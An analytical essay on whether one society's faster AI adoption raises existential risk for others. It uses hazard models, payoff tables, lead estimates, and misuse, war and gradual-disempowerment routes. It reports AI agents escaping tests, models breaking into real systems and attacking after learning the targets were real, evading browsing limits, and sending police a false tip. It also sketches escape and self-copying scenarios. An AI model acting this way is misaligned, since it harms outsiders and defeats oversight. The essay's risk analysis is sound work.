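# Does One Society's Faster Adoption of Powerful AI Raise Existential Risk for Others?

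## What does it mean for one society's use of AI to endanger another?

A country that adopts artificial intelligence quickly may grow richer, healthier and militarily stronger than its neighbours. It may also raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills or disempowers people everywhere, including people in countries that adopted it slowly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a similar premise, that building more capable AI puts all of humanity at risk, not only the states that build it. It is less clear whether using AI does the same, partly because the question combines several claims that need different evidence.

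Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It includes a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a terrible war whose survivors could rebuild. Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, or could do so with modest further progress. Much of the worry about it concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Finke also lists engineered pandemics and the failure of military deterrence, which people might bring about while keeping full control of their AI.

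Adoption means using AI in a society's economy, government and armed forces, such as when a hospital lets software read its scans or a tax office lets it choose whom to audit. Development means the research and training that produce more capable AI. A country can do much of one and little of the other. For example, a country with no major AI laboratory could still adopt AI quickly by using open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run because their makers have published the trained parameters. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) relies on the same distinction to argue that the United States could slow its AI research while continuing to deploy AI.

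Adoption and development affect each other. Sales to users help pay for the next round of training, but serving those users also takes chips away from research, as the economist Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). When a laboratory uses AI to design its next AI, it is adopting and developing at once. Most research on competition and catastrophe studies development. Applying its results to adoption requires also assuming either that wide use speeds up development or that wide use is dangerous in itself.

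### Who leads in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI by roughly three to nine months, depending on who measures and what they measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best publicly available model on 3 December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. The best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an earlier Claude reached 93 days before. In April, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave nine months as the upper end of the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 came from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months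 on average and never by less than four. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The leading systems therefore fit the definition of powerful AI, at least under its clause about modest further progress.

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from method. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A month later the figure was 93, because this kind of lag grows by a day every day and drops only when the follower releases something better. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that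 the same model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a related index.

Raschka also compares downloadable models with closed ones, so a gap between countries can only be inferred from his comparison. America's own best open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, and laboratories in any country may have stronger systems that they haven't released. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months for the first months of 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the difference in performance between the two countries as around 3 percent. Percentage differences in scores are hard to interpret, and even a small one can mean a lag of months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8 percent below the leader, which corresponded to a lag of about three months.

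The gap also varies by skill. In July, British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average, while Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, completed 17. The testers also gave the models 41 tasks about turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The strongest models reached the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on 20 of these tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the gap in months.

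These comparisons cover what models can do, but how much AI a country can put to work also depends on its compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that run the models. The gap in compute is far larger. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, enough to run about nine times as many AI workers if the models were equally good. If China spent half its compute on research and American laboratories spent the same amount, the United States would have roughly 17 times as much left over for use. Even in a country with plenty of chips, though, hospitals and ministries may be slow to adopt AI.

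### How hazard adds up

Hazard is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan uses a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The twelve months add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the chance of a catastrophe during the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each month adds risk only if it has not already happened. At the same hazard, the chance is about 45 percent over five years and about 70 percent over ten.

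A hazard of 2 percent a month for six months also gives 11 percent. The total risk depends on the monthly hazard multiplied by the number of months it lasts, and faster adoption can raise one while lowering the other. So it isn't obvious, before looking at any evidence, that faster adoption is more dangerous.

Gan's model splits the monthly hazard into parts that roughly match adoption and development:

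hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, v is the speed at which capability rises, k is the danger that each unit of progress adds because nobody yet knows the new model's properties, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both h and k. If every laboratory stopped training stronger models, k × v would immediately fall to zero. The danger h would remain, but it would shrink as researchers learned more about the systems already in use.

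In the model, h depends on how capable the AI is, not on how many offices, factories or armies use it, so h is only a rough measure of the danger of adoption. A country could plausibly also raise h by using the same AI more widely, but that is a further assumption.

### A cost that somebody else pays

Economists use the word externality for a harm or benefit that an action brings to people who had no part in the decision. For example, a factory owner may not pay for the harm that the factory's smoke does to its neighbours. Gan uses "hazard externality" for the catastrophe risk that one AI company adds for its rivals and therefore doesn't count in its own decisions. The idea extends fairly easily to countries, since a disaster that ends everyone's future harms each person just as much however many people it affects.

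Suppose there are two countries, A and B, and each can either adopt powerful AI faster or hold back. Count gains and losses in percent of a country's future, as that country values it. Faster adoption is worth 3 to the country that does it. It also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that ends every country's future, which costs A and B 2 each. (The numbers are invented, to show the structure.)

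| | B holds back | B adopts faster |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +1 |
| A adopts faster | A: +1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If only A speeds up, it gains 3 and loses 2, ending up 1 ahead, while B loses 2 and gains nothing. If both speed up, each gains 3 and loses 4, ending up 1 worse off than if both had held back. Yet whatever B does, A does better by speeding up. A ends up with +1 rather than 0 if B holds back, and −1 rather than −2 if B speeds up. The same is true for B, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

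A counts the full 2 points of risk to its own people and leaves out only the 2 points that fall on B. If A acts alone, it cannot fully compensate B, because its net gain of 1 is less than B's loss of 2.

The trap exists only for a middle range of risks. If each country's faster adoption added 1 point of risk for both countries instead of 2, both could go ahead and each would end up 1 point better off. If it added 4 points, neither would go ahead, because the added risk would exceed its own benefit of 3. With two countries, the trap therefore exists when the added risk is between 1.5 and 3 points. With ten such countries, the lower limit drops to 0.3, because each bears the risk that all ten create. The more countries can add to a shared danger, the less each needs to add for sensible national choices to leave everyone worse off.

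The example leaves out any benefit B might get from A's adoption, such as new medicines or cheaper goods. It also leaves out possible disagreement between the two governments about the 2, or about whether any gain could justify such a risk. It doesn't include a race, meaning competition in which arriving before a rival brings a reward, because A gets the same 3 points whether or not B moves. Such a reward would give both countries another reason to hurry, and perhaps to skimp on safety measures.

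### Three claims in one question

The claim that A's faster adoption endangers B may mean that A's AI could itself harm B. Something like this has happened on a small scale. Parrack recounts that over the summer of 2026, AI agents from the American company OpenAI took over a German software wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. Those agents had escaped from test environments, so the episode is more about development than adoption, and it was nowhere near existential. But it shows that a system's errors can harm people on a different continent from those who run it.

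A different claim is that A's adoption makes B hurry. This could be true even if A's own systems were perfectly safe. If B, afraid of falling behind, rushed in a way that added 2 points of risk, a third country that did nothing would be 2 points worse off, partly because of A's choice. Testing this claim requires looking at what governments and companies in B decide and why, since inspecting A's AI would not settle it.

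Another claim is that A's adoption makes the world more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. This depends on what would happen if A held back, and someone else may go first. Amodei makes a similar argument about development, saying that declining to build AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. (Amodei runs a company that builds AI, and in the same passage he calls building it too fast reckless.) Suppose that if A holds back, a less careful country C takes its place and adds 3 points of risk where A would have added 2. B is then 1 point safer if A goes ahead, even though A's AI is dangerous. But if C goes ahead regardless, A's 2 points are added to C's 3. The second case seems the more natural default for adoption, since one country's use of AI in its hospitals and ministries does not stop another from doing the same.

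One can write the change in B's risk as d + i − s, where d is the danger from A's own AI, i is the danger that others add by hurrying in response to A's progress, and s is the danger that A's move prevents, which would have come from someone else if A had held back. If d is 2, i is 1 and s is 0, B's risk rises by 3 points; if s is 4 instead, it falls by 1. The term s is probably the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what another country would have done.

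## How could a disaster that begins in one country reach the rest?

Harm from AI in one country could reach others in several ways. An AI system might escape control and act across computer networks, people elsewhere might steal, copy or misuse a dangerous capability, or AI might make war more likely. Each of these could kill a great many people without being an existential catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split the path to an existential outcome into steps. A dangerous process has to have serious effects in the world, spread widely, outrun the people trying to stop it and grow into a catastrophe for civilisation. The catastrophe then has to defeat attempts to preserve or rebuild what is left. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for an early one doesn't carry over to the rest. Extinction is especially demanding, because people live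 in so many different places and circumstances that some may survive even an unprecedented disaster. But people might live through the other existential outcomes, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence. (Influence could also drain away gradually, without any disaster.)

### AI systems that escape control

AI developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which actions that earn a high score become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training, so a model that looks well-behaved may act differently once people use it. Whatever its goal, a model will usually be better able to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody switches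 it off. A capable enough model with the wrong goal might therefore copy itself to other computers, hack into critical systems or persuade people to leave it running.

A program can cross a border in a fraction of a second, but a government has legal authority to close data centres only on its own territory. It needs other countries' help to shut down copies running abroad. Rendall and colleagues mention a scenario by the researcher Lukas Gloor in which an AI sends its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose, along with engineering instructions and a promise of world domination. A copy protected by a government would probably be much harder to remove than one hidden on a hijacked server.

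Something like the beginning of this route has already happened. In four incidents, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations while being tested on their hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some test runs, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

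An honest mistake is probably only part of the explanation, even though Claude had every reason to think the targets were fake. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5, one of its most powerful models, acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but still attacked them. In a separate test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations.

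These were all hacking exercises, run with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder behaviour in other evaluations and in the company's own everyday use of Claude. It describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got at data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own browsing. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies.

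Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, one of which was a police website's page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It used a form on the site to send the police a made-up tip about seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the police system flagged the tip as spam and that nobody investigated it. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal, but it has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

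It is hard to estimate a rate from these figures. Four break-ins among 481 million transcripts is a tiny share, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The much higher share, nine runs in 43, comes from one exercise that asked for a cyberattack.

The incidents also lacked nearly everything that would make a loss of control existential. In the four break-ins, the models kept to the exercise and sometimes tried to stop. They never worked with other agents or hid what they had done. An existential loss of control would need a system that hides, keeps itself running after people notice it, gets enough computing power to go on acting, and can do something that people across the world cannot survive or reverse.

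How far current models are from this is a matter of judgement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

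This reason for a low estimate is uncomfortable because it gets weaker with each more capable model. The review was also limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the commentary site ai.rud.is, noted that the company had itself raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

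The risk from this route seems to come more from developing AI than from adopting it. In the same report, Anthropic argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when they are used inside the company. AI that works on its successors is a particular worry. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

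Wide adoption could still make an escape worse. An escaped AI agent would be harder to spot among millions of legitimate ones, and it could do more damage where software already runs payments and the power grid. Both points are plausible, but the incidents of 2026 don't test them because those incidents occurred during evaluations and a laboratory's own use.

### Capabilities that leak or that people misuse

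A disaster could happen even if AI always obeys people. Suppose a company in country A trains a model that can break into well-defended networks. A criminal in country B might buy access and trick the model into helping. A spy might steal the model's weights, or a rival laboratory might work out how to build something similar. If anyone then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, its makers cannot recall it, and users can strip out its safeguards. Country C then faces a danger that began in country A, whatever A's government does.

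The skill in question now exists. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the institute's hardest test of this kind. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
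|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak path for models to find. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

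The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The test therefore shows that the models can get through good defences, but not that they could do it while defenders were responding.

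OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to the ones it considers risky. An attacker would also need much more than one answer from a model to carry out a whole attack.

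This protection hardly matters for open-weight models, since whoever holds the weights can remove it. If the lag of six to seven months in cyber skills that Barry reported holds, anyone could download models with roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by about the middle of 2027. The lag varies a lot, but this extrapolation gives some idea of how long a dangerous skill stays confined to the leading country.

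It is hard to see how a cyberattack alone could cause an existential disaster. It could kill many people by blacking out cities and shutting hospitals. But to threaten humanity's future, it would have to bring down essential systems in most of the world at once and keep them down for so long that the survivors could never rebuild. Meanwhile, people would be repairing the damage, and some places depend far less on computers than others. A cyberattack seems more likely to contribute to an existential disaster by setting off something else, such as a nuclear war.

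Biological weapons are a more direct threat, because a contagious disease spreads by itself, including to countries with hardly any AI. To be existential, a pandemic would have to get past quarantines and medical countermeasures nearly everywhere, and either reach isolated populations too or leave the survivors permanently unable to recover. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could help states or smaller groups invent new biological weapons. That would matter more than help with known weapons, which governments can at least prepare for.

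The evidence on whether safeguards would hold here is not very reassuring. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, and revised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. The new rating was still no higher than "low". The gap shows that a safeguard can fail for most of a year before its makers notice, though it doesn't show that anyone built or tried to build a weapon.

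Development drives this route too, since someone has to create a dangerous capability before anyone can steal or misuse it. A hospital in A that starts using an existing model to read scans gives attackers in B no new capability. Adoption has a smaller and more mixed effect. Selling access to a model gives more people a chance to misuse it, and a society that runs on AI gives attackers more targets. But defenders can use the same AI capabilities to find and fix flaws in software that the whole world uses, in which case A's adoption makes B safer.

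### War

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would make war more likely. One reason they give is that armed forces that automate their weapons can act faster, which leaves their opponents less time to decide how to respond in a crisis. That pressure might extend to nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances about keeping humans involved in launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would stick to such a limit. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent, and suggest that automation could appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground.

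An automated system might make some decisions more rationally than a frightened general would. But it might miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary might be able to manipulate it. Officials who trusted it too much would pass on its errors.

Governments may also be unsure which of them is stronger. They can count planes and missile silos by satellite, but nobody can count AI capability that way, and tests of it are imprecise, as the differing estimates of America's lead over China show. Two governments might therefore both expect to win the same war. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

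Then there is the fear of a first strike. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers an attack can still retaliate, typically with missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find and destroy those weapons, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. To see why this matters, take a government in a crisis that can either wait or strike. If it waits, there is a chance p that the enemy strikes first, which costs it 100. If it strikes first, it suffers a smaller loss L from whatever retaliation the enemy can still manage. It does better by striking when

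p × 100 > L

To use invented numbers, suppose most of the enemy's weapons would survive a first strike, so that L is 90. Striking then makes sense only if the government is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If AI could destroy most of those weapons, L might fall to 40, and the government would need to be only more than 40 percent sure. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has more reason to suspect the other, which raises p further.

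The political scientist James Fearon is less worried. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could thwart such attacks with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In the example, L would then stay close to 90 and deterrence would survive. This seems a strong reply to the claim that AI will make a disarming strike possible, but a weaker one to the claim that AI will make governments fear such a strike. Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified worries could make states quick to strike. In a crisis, leaders act on the value of L they believe in. Countermeasures would therefore have to be convincing as well as effective, which is difficult when armed forces keep the details secret.

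A government might also attack before any crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a similar gamble would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rivalry over AI could also lead to war over Taiwan, which is already the subject of a dispute and produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

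These arguments rest on history and on reasoning about incentives, since no two countries with powerful AI have yet faced each other in a nuclear crisis. The same paper acknowledges that AI could also reduce these risks by helping to monitor arms-control agreements, reducing misperception and creating enough wealth to ease some conflicts.

A war between A and B could devastate a country that had no part in their rivalry. It would be existential only if it destroyed the conditions for recovery everywhere, left the victor in permanent control of the world, or pushed the combatants into giving AI powers they could not take back. Rendall and colleagues take permanent tyranny seriously as a possible result of superintelligence, and they don't assume that an American victory would prevent it, because a monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

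Adoption matters more on this route than on the others. Putting AI into weapons and command systems is itself adoption, and it shortens decision times even if nobody trains a stronger model. But the fear that a rival will suddenly leap ahead comes mainly from development, which is what Rendall and colleagues mostly discuss. Civilian adoption could also contribute. Scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, and if AI made A's economy grow much faster than B's, B might come to fear A even if A had built no new weapons. Whether AI will make growth that uneven is unknown.

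### How likely do experts think extinction is?

Experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Rendall and colleagues cite another result from the survey, that 40 percent thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. These are different predictions, since an AI could seek power and fail to get it.

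Many leading researchers also signed a 2023 statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show concern but not a particular probability, because someone could sincerely sign whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent. That year, Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI and concluded that one could not be extremely confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none.

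Fearon questions whether people can say anything useful about a superintelligence that they are assumed to be unable to imagine. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as was true of viruses before modern medicine. That seems right, but it only removes a reason for dismissing the risk and doesn't show whether the risk is closer to 1 percent or 10 percent.

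Some of the disagreement may arise because moderate differences about each step compound over several steps. Suppose a dangerous process has begun and must still pass through the five steps that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, from serious effects to a failed recovery. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened should put the chance of an existential outcome at about 3 percent. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance should put it at about 33 percent, roughly ten times as high. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability.

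The survey is also three years old. Its respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, whereas many experts now expect this within a decade. If they are right, there is less time to make such systems safe than the respondents expected. METR judged the risk low mainly because the models that one company had in July were not yet capable enough. That judgement is consistent with the survey's higher estimates, which concerned whatever AI may become.

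## Does wide use of AI in one country push others to hand over control?

People could lose control of their future gradually, without any event as noticeable as a rogue AI, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. A government might let AI run more of the economy, the administration and the armed forces because AI does the work better or more cheaply. If this makes the country stronger, its rivals might do the same to keep up, and eventually people could have little influence in any of these countries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known version of this argument.

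### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument begins with two reasons why economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. For example, shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century.

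Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator therefore has some reason to educate people and keep them fairly content, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Their closest comparison is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income. It needs its citizens' taxes less, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

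If AI did most of the work, both kinds of influence would shrink. Strikers have no leverage when software can do their jobs, and a government with automated surveillance might stop a protest before it began. AI would also be better than people at pursuing whatever these systems already reward, including harmful things such as addictive entertainment. The early results could be misleading: in a simplified simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

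Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state supported people, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that had grown rich on AI could also use their money to influence the state. Making AI more obedient would not be enough to prevent this, because a ministry's software could follow its instructions exactly while the ministry had less and less reason to do what citizens wanted.

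It is unclear how much people's rights depend on their usefulness. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians in many democracies seek their support. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Both cases suggest that established rights can outlast the need that may have helped create them. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, and Norway still taxes its citizens' wages, so we can't learn much from either case about a state that needs almost nobody.

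### The pressure from other countries

Kulveit and colleagues expect geopolitical competition to be one of the main reasons governments adopt AI. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation could be at a serious disadvantage against one that gives AI more power. They think moving first brings an advantage in military uses, economic planning and diplomacy. A country that refuses to give AI more power may keep its own people in charge, but the most powerful economies would then belong to the states whose people had lost the most influence.

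To see how the pressure works, suppose that countries A and B both use AI but keep people in charge of it. Either could go further and hand over control, meaning that AI makes important decisions which people no longer review and could not easily reverse. This brings a gain b from extra output and a further gain r from being stronger than the rival, who loses the same amount. It also has a cost c, because the country's people lose influence. A government that counts all of this will hand over control first if

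b + r > c

Suppose b is 1, r is 3 and c is 2 (again, invented numbers). If only A hands over control, A gains 2 points and B loses 3. B can reduce its loss to 1 point by handing over control too, since neither country is then stronger. But A's gain of 2 also becomes a loss of 1, leaving both countries worse off than when they started.

Here, B's people lose influence because of how their own government responds to A, not because a disaster spreads from A to B. The trap depends heavily on r, the advantage a country gains from removing people from control rather than from using AI in the first place. If r were 0.5 instead of 3, neither country would hand over control, even if the other already had.

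A government might not count c in full. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if they stay under control, don't build their own power bases or raise moral objections to orders. Some rulers would see that as a benefit. They might hand over control even without a rival, in which case A's adoption would not have caused B's.

### Why the result could be existential

People might keep comfortable incomes but lose influence as more and more of the economy serves AI operations unrelated to human needs. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and regard it as an enormous loss of human potential. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, which could end in extinction.

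That version would be an existential catastrophe only if it were worldwide and permanent. Competition is supposed to make it worldwide. The argument for permanence is that terrible regimes have always needed people and have tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic human needs, while a regime with automated farms, factories and police would not depend on people in that way.

This seems the weakest part of the argument, at least for the comfortable version. People who still owned most of the world's wealth and could still vote might be able to take back control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The comparison supports the claim that wealth doesn't guarantee influence. But many aristocrats went on living very well,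 so it is weak evidence that people would end up unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't put a number on it. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would go extinct as a result of gradually ceding control to AI, with most of that probability in the 2030s. His personal estimate is far higher than most of the AI researchers in Grace's survey would give for extinction from any AI-related cause.

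Dan Hendrycks had reached a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions and build on the successful ones. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armed forces to favour selfish AI systems, possibly leading to human extinction. But developers choose which systems to copy, as dog breeders do, and could choose obedient ones. The evolutionary argument therefore works only if competition is fierce enough to override a preference for obedient systems. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not need this condition, because people could lose influence even if every AI were obedient.

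In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) describes a scenario in which AI causes several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, easier access to weapons and lower wages. These harms make each other worse and together destroy humanity's long-term potential. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with, and that no AI has limitless ambitions.

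Some of these harms come directly from adoption. Bales notes that software that makes more mistakes than people could still spread because it is cheap, while more reliable software could cause bigger accidents if many services depended on it. He compares his approach to NASA's study of how a mission might fail, and he deliberately leaves aside how AI might help. His model is a reason to investigate such a catastrophe, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is likely.

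### How much countries use AI now

The best cross-country figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during each quarter. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter. Second-quarter figures appear in a September 2026 report by the Thai news site RYT9 and in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

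| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The United States builds the most capable models but ranks only 21st in using them. The United Arab Emirates ranks first and Singapore second, with 64.3 percent, and neither country builds any of the strongest models.

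These figures are a poor measure of how much control people have handed to AI, because they count someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe the same as someone who lets AI run a business. Microsoft calculates them from activity on its own products, then adjusts for factors such as its market share and how many people are online. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. These are some of the countries whose reaction to American adoption matters most.

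The figures also show little sign that rivalry drives adoption. Microsoft attributed the rapid growth in Asia at the start of the year partly to AI getting better at Asian languages. People seem to have started using it because it had become more useful to them. But hardly anyone uses a chatbot to strengthen their country, so the figures are weak evidence of what governments would do.

Governments sometimes adopt AI for domestic reasons. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement, as a measure against corruption. The US Defense Department's Project Maven, which began in 2017 by using AI to pick out objects in drone footage, is closer to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, justified it by the need to keep an advantage over increasingly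 capable adversaries. Maven began as an aid to human analysts, though, so it is an example of pressure to adopt AI but not yet of handing over control.

### From use to development

Wide use can also affect other countries by speeding up the development of stronger AI, most directly through the money from sales. A country's size matters more to those sales than its adoption rate. The United Arab Emirates has about 7 million users by Microsoft's measure, while the United States has about 70 million. Sales also depend a lot on which AI people use, since someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer pays its developer nothing.

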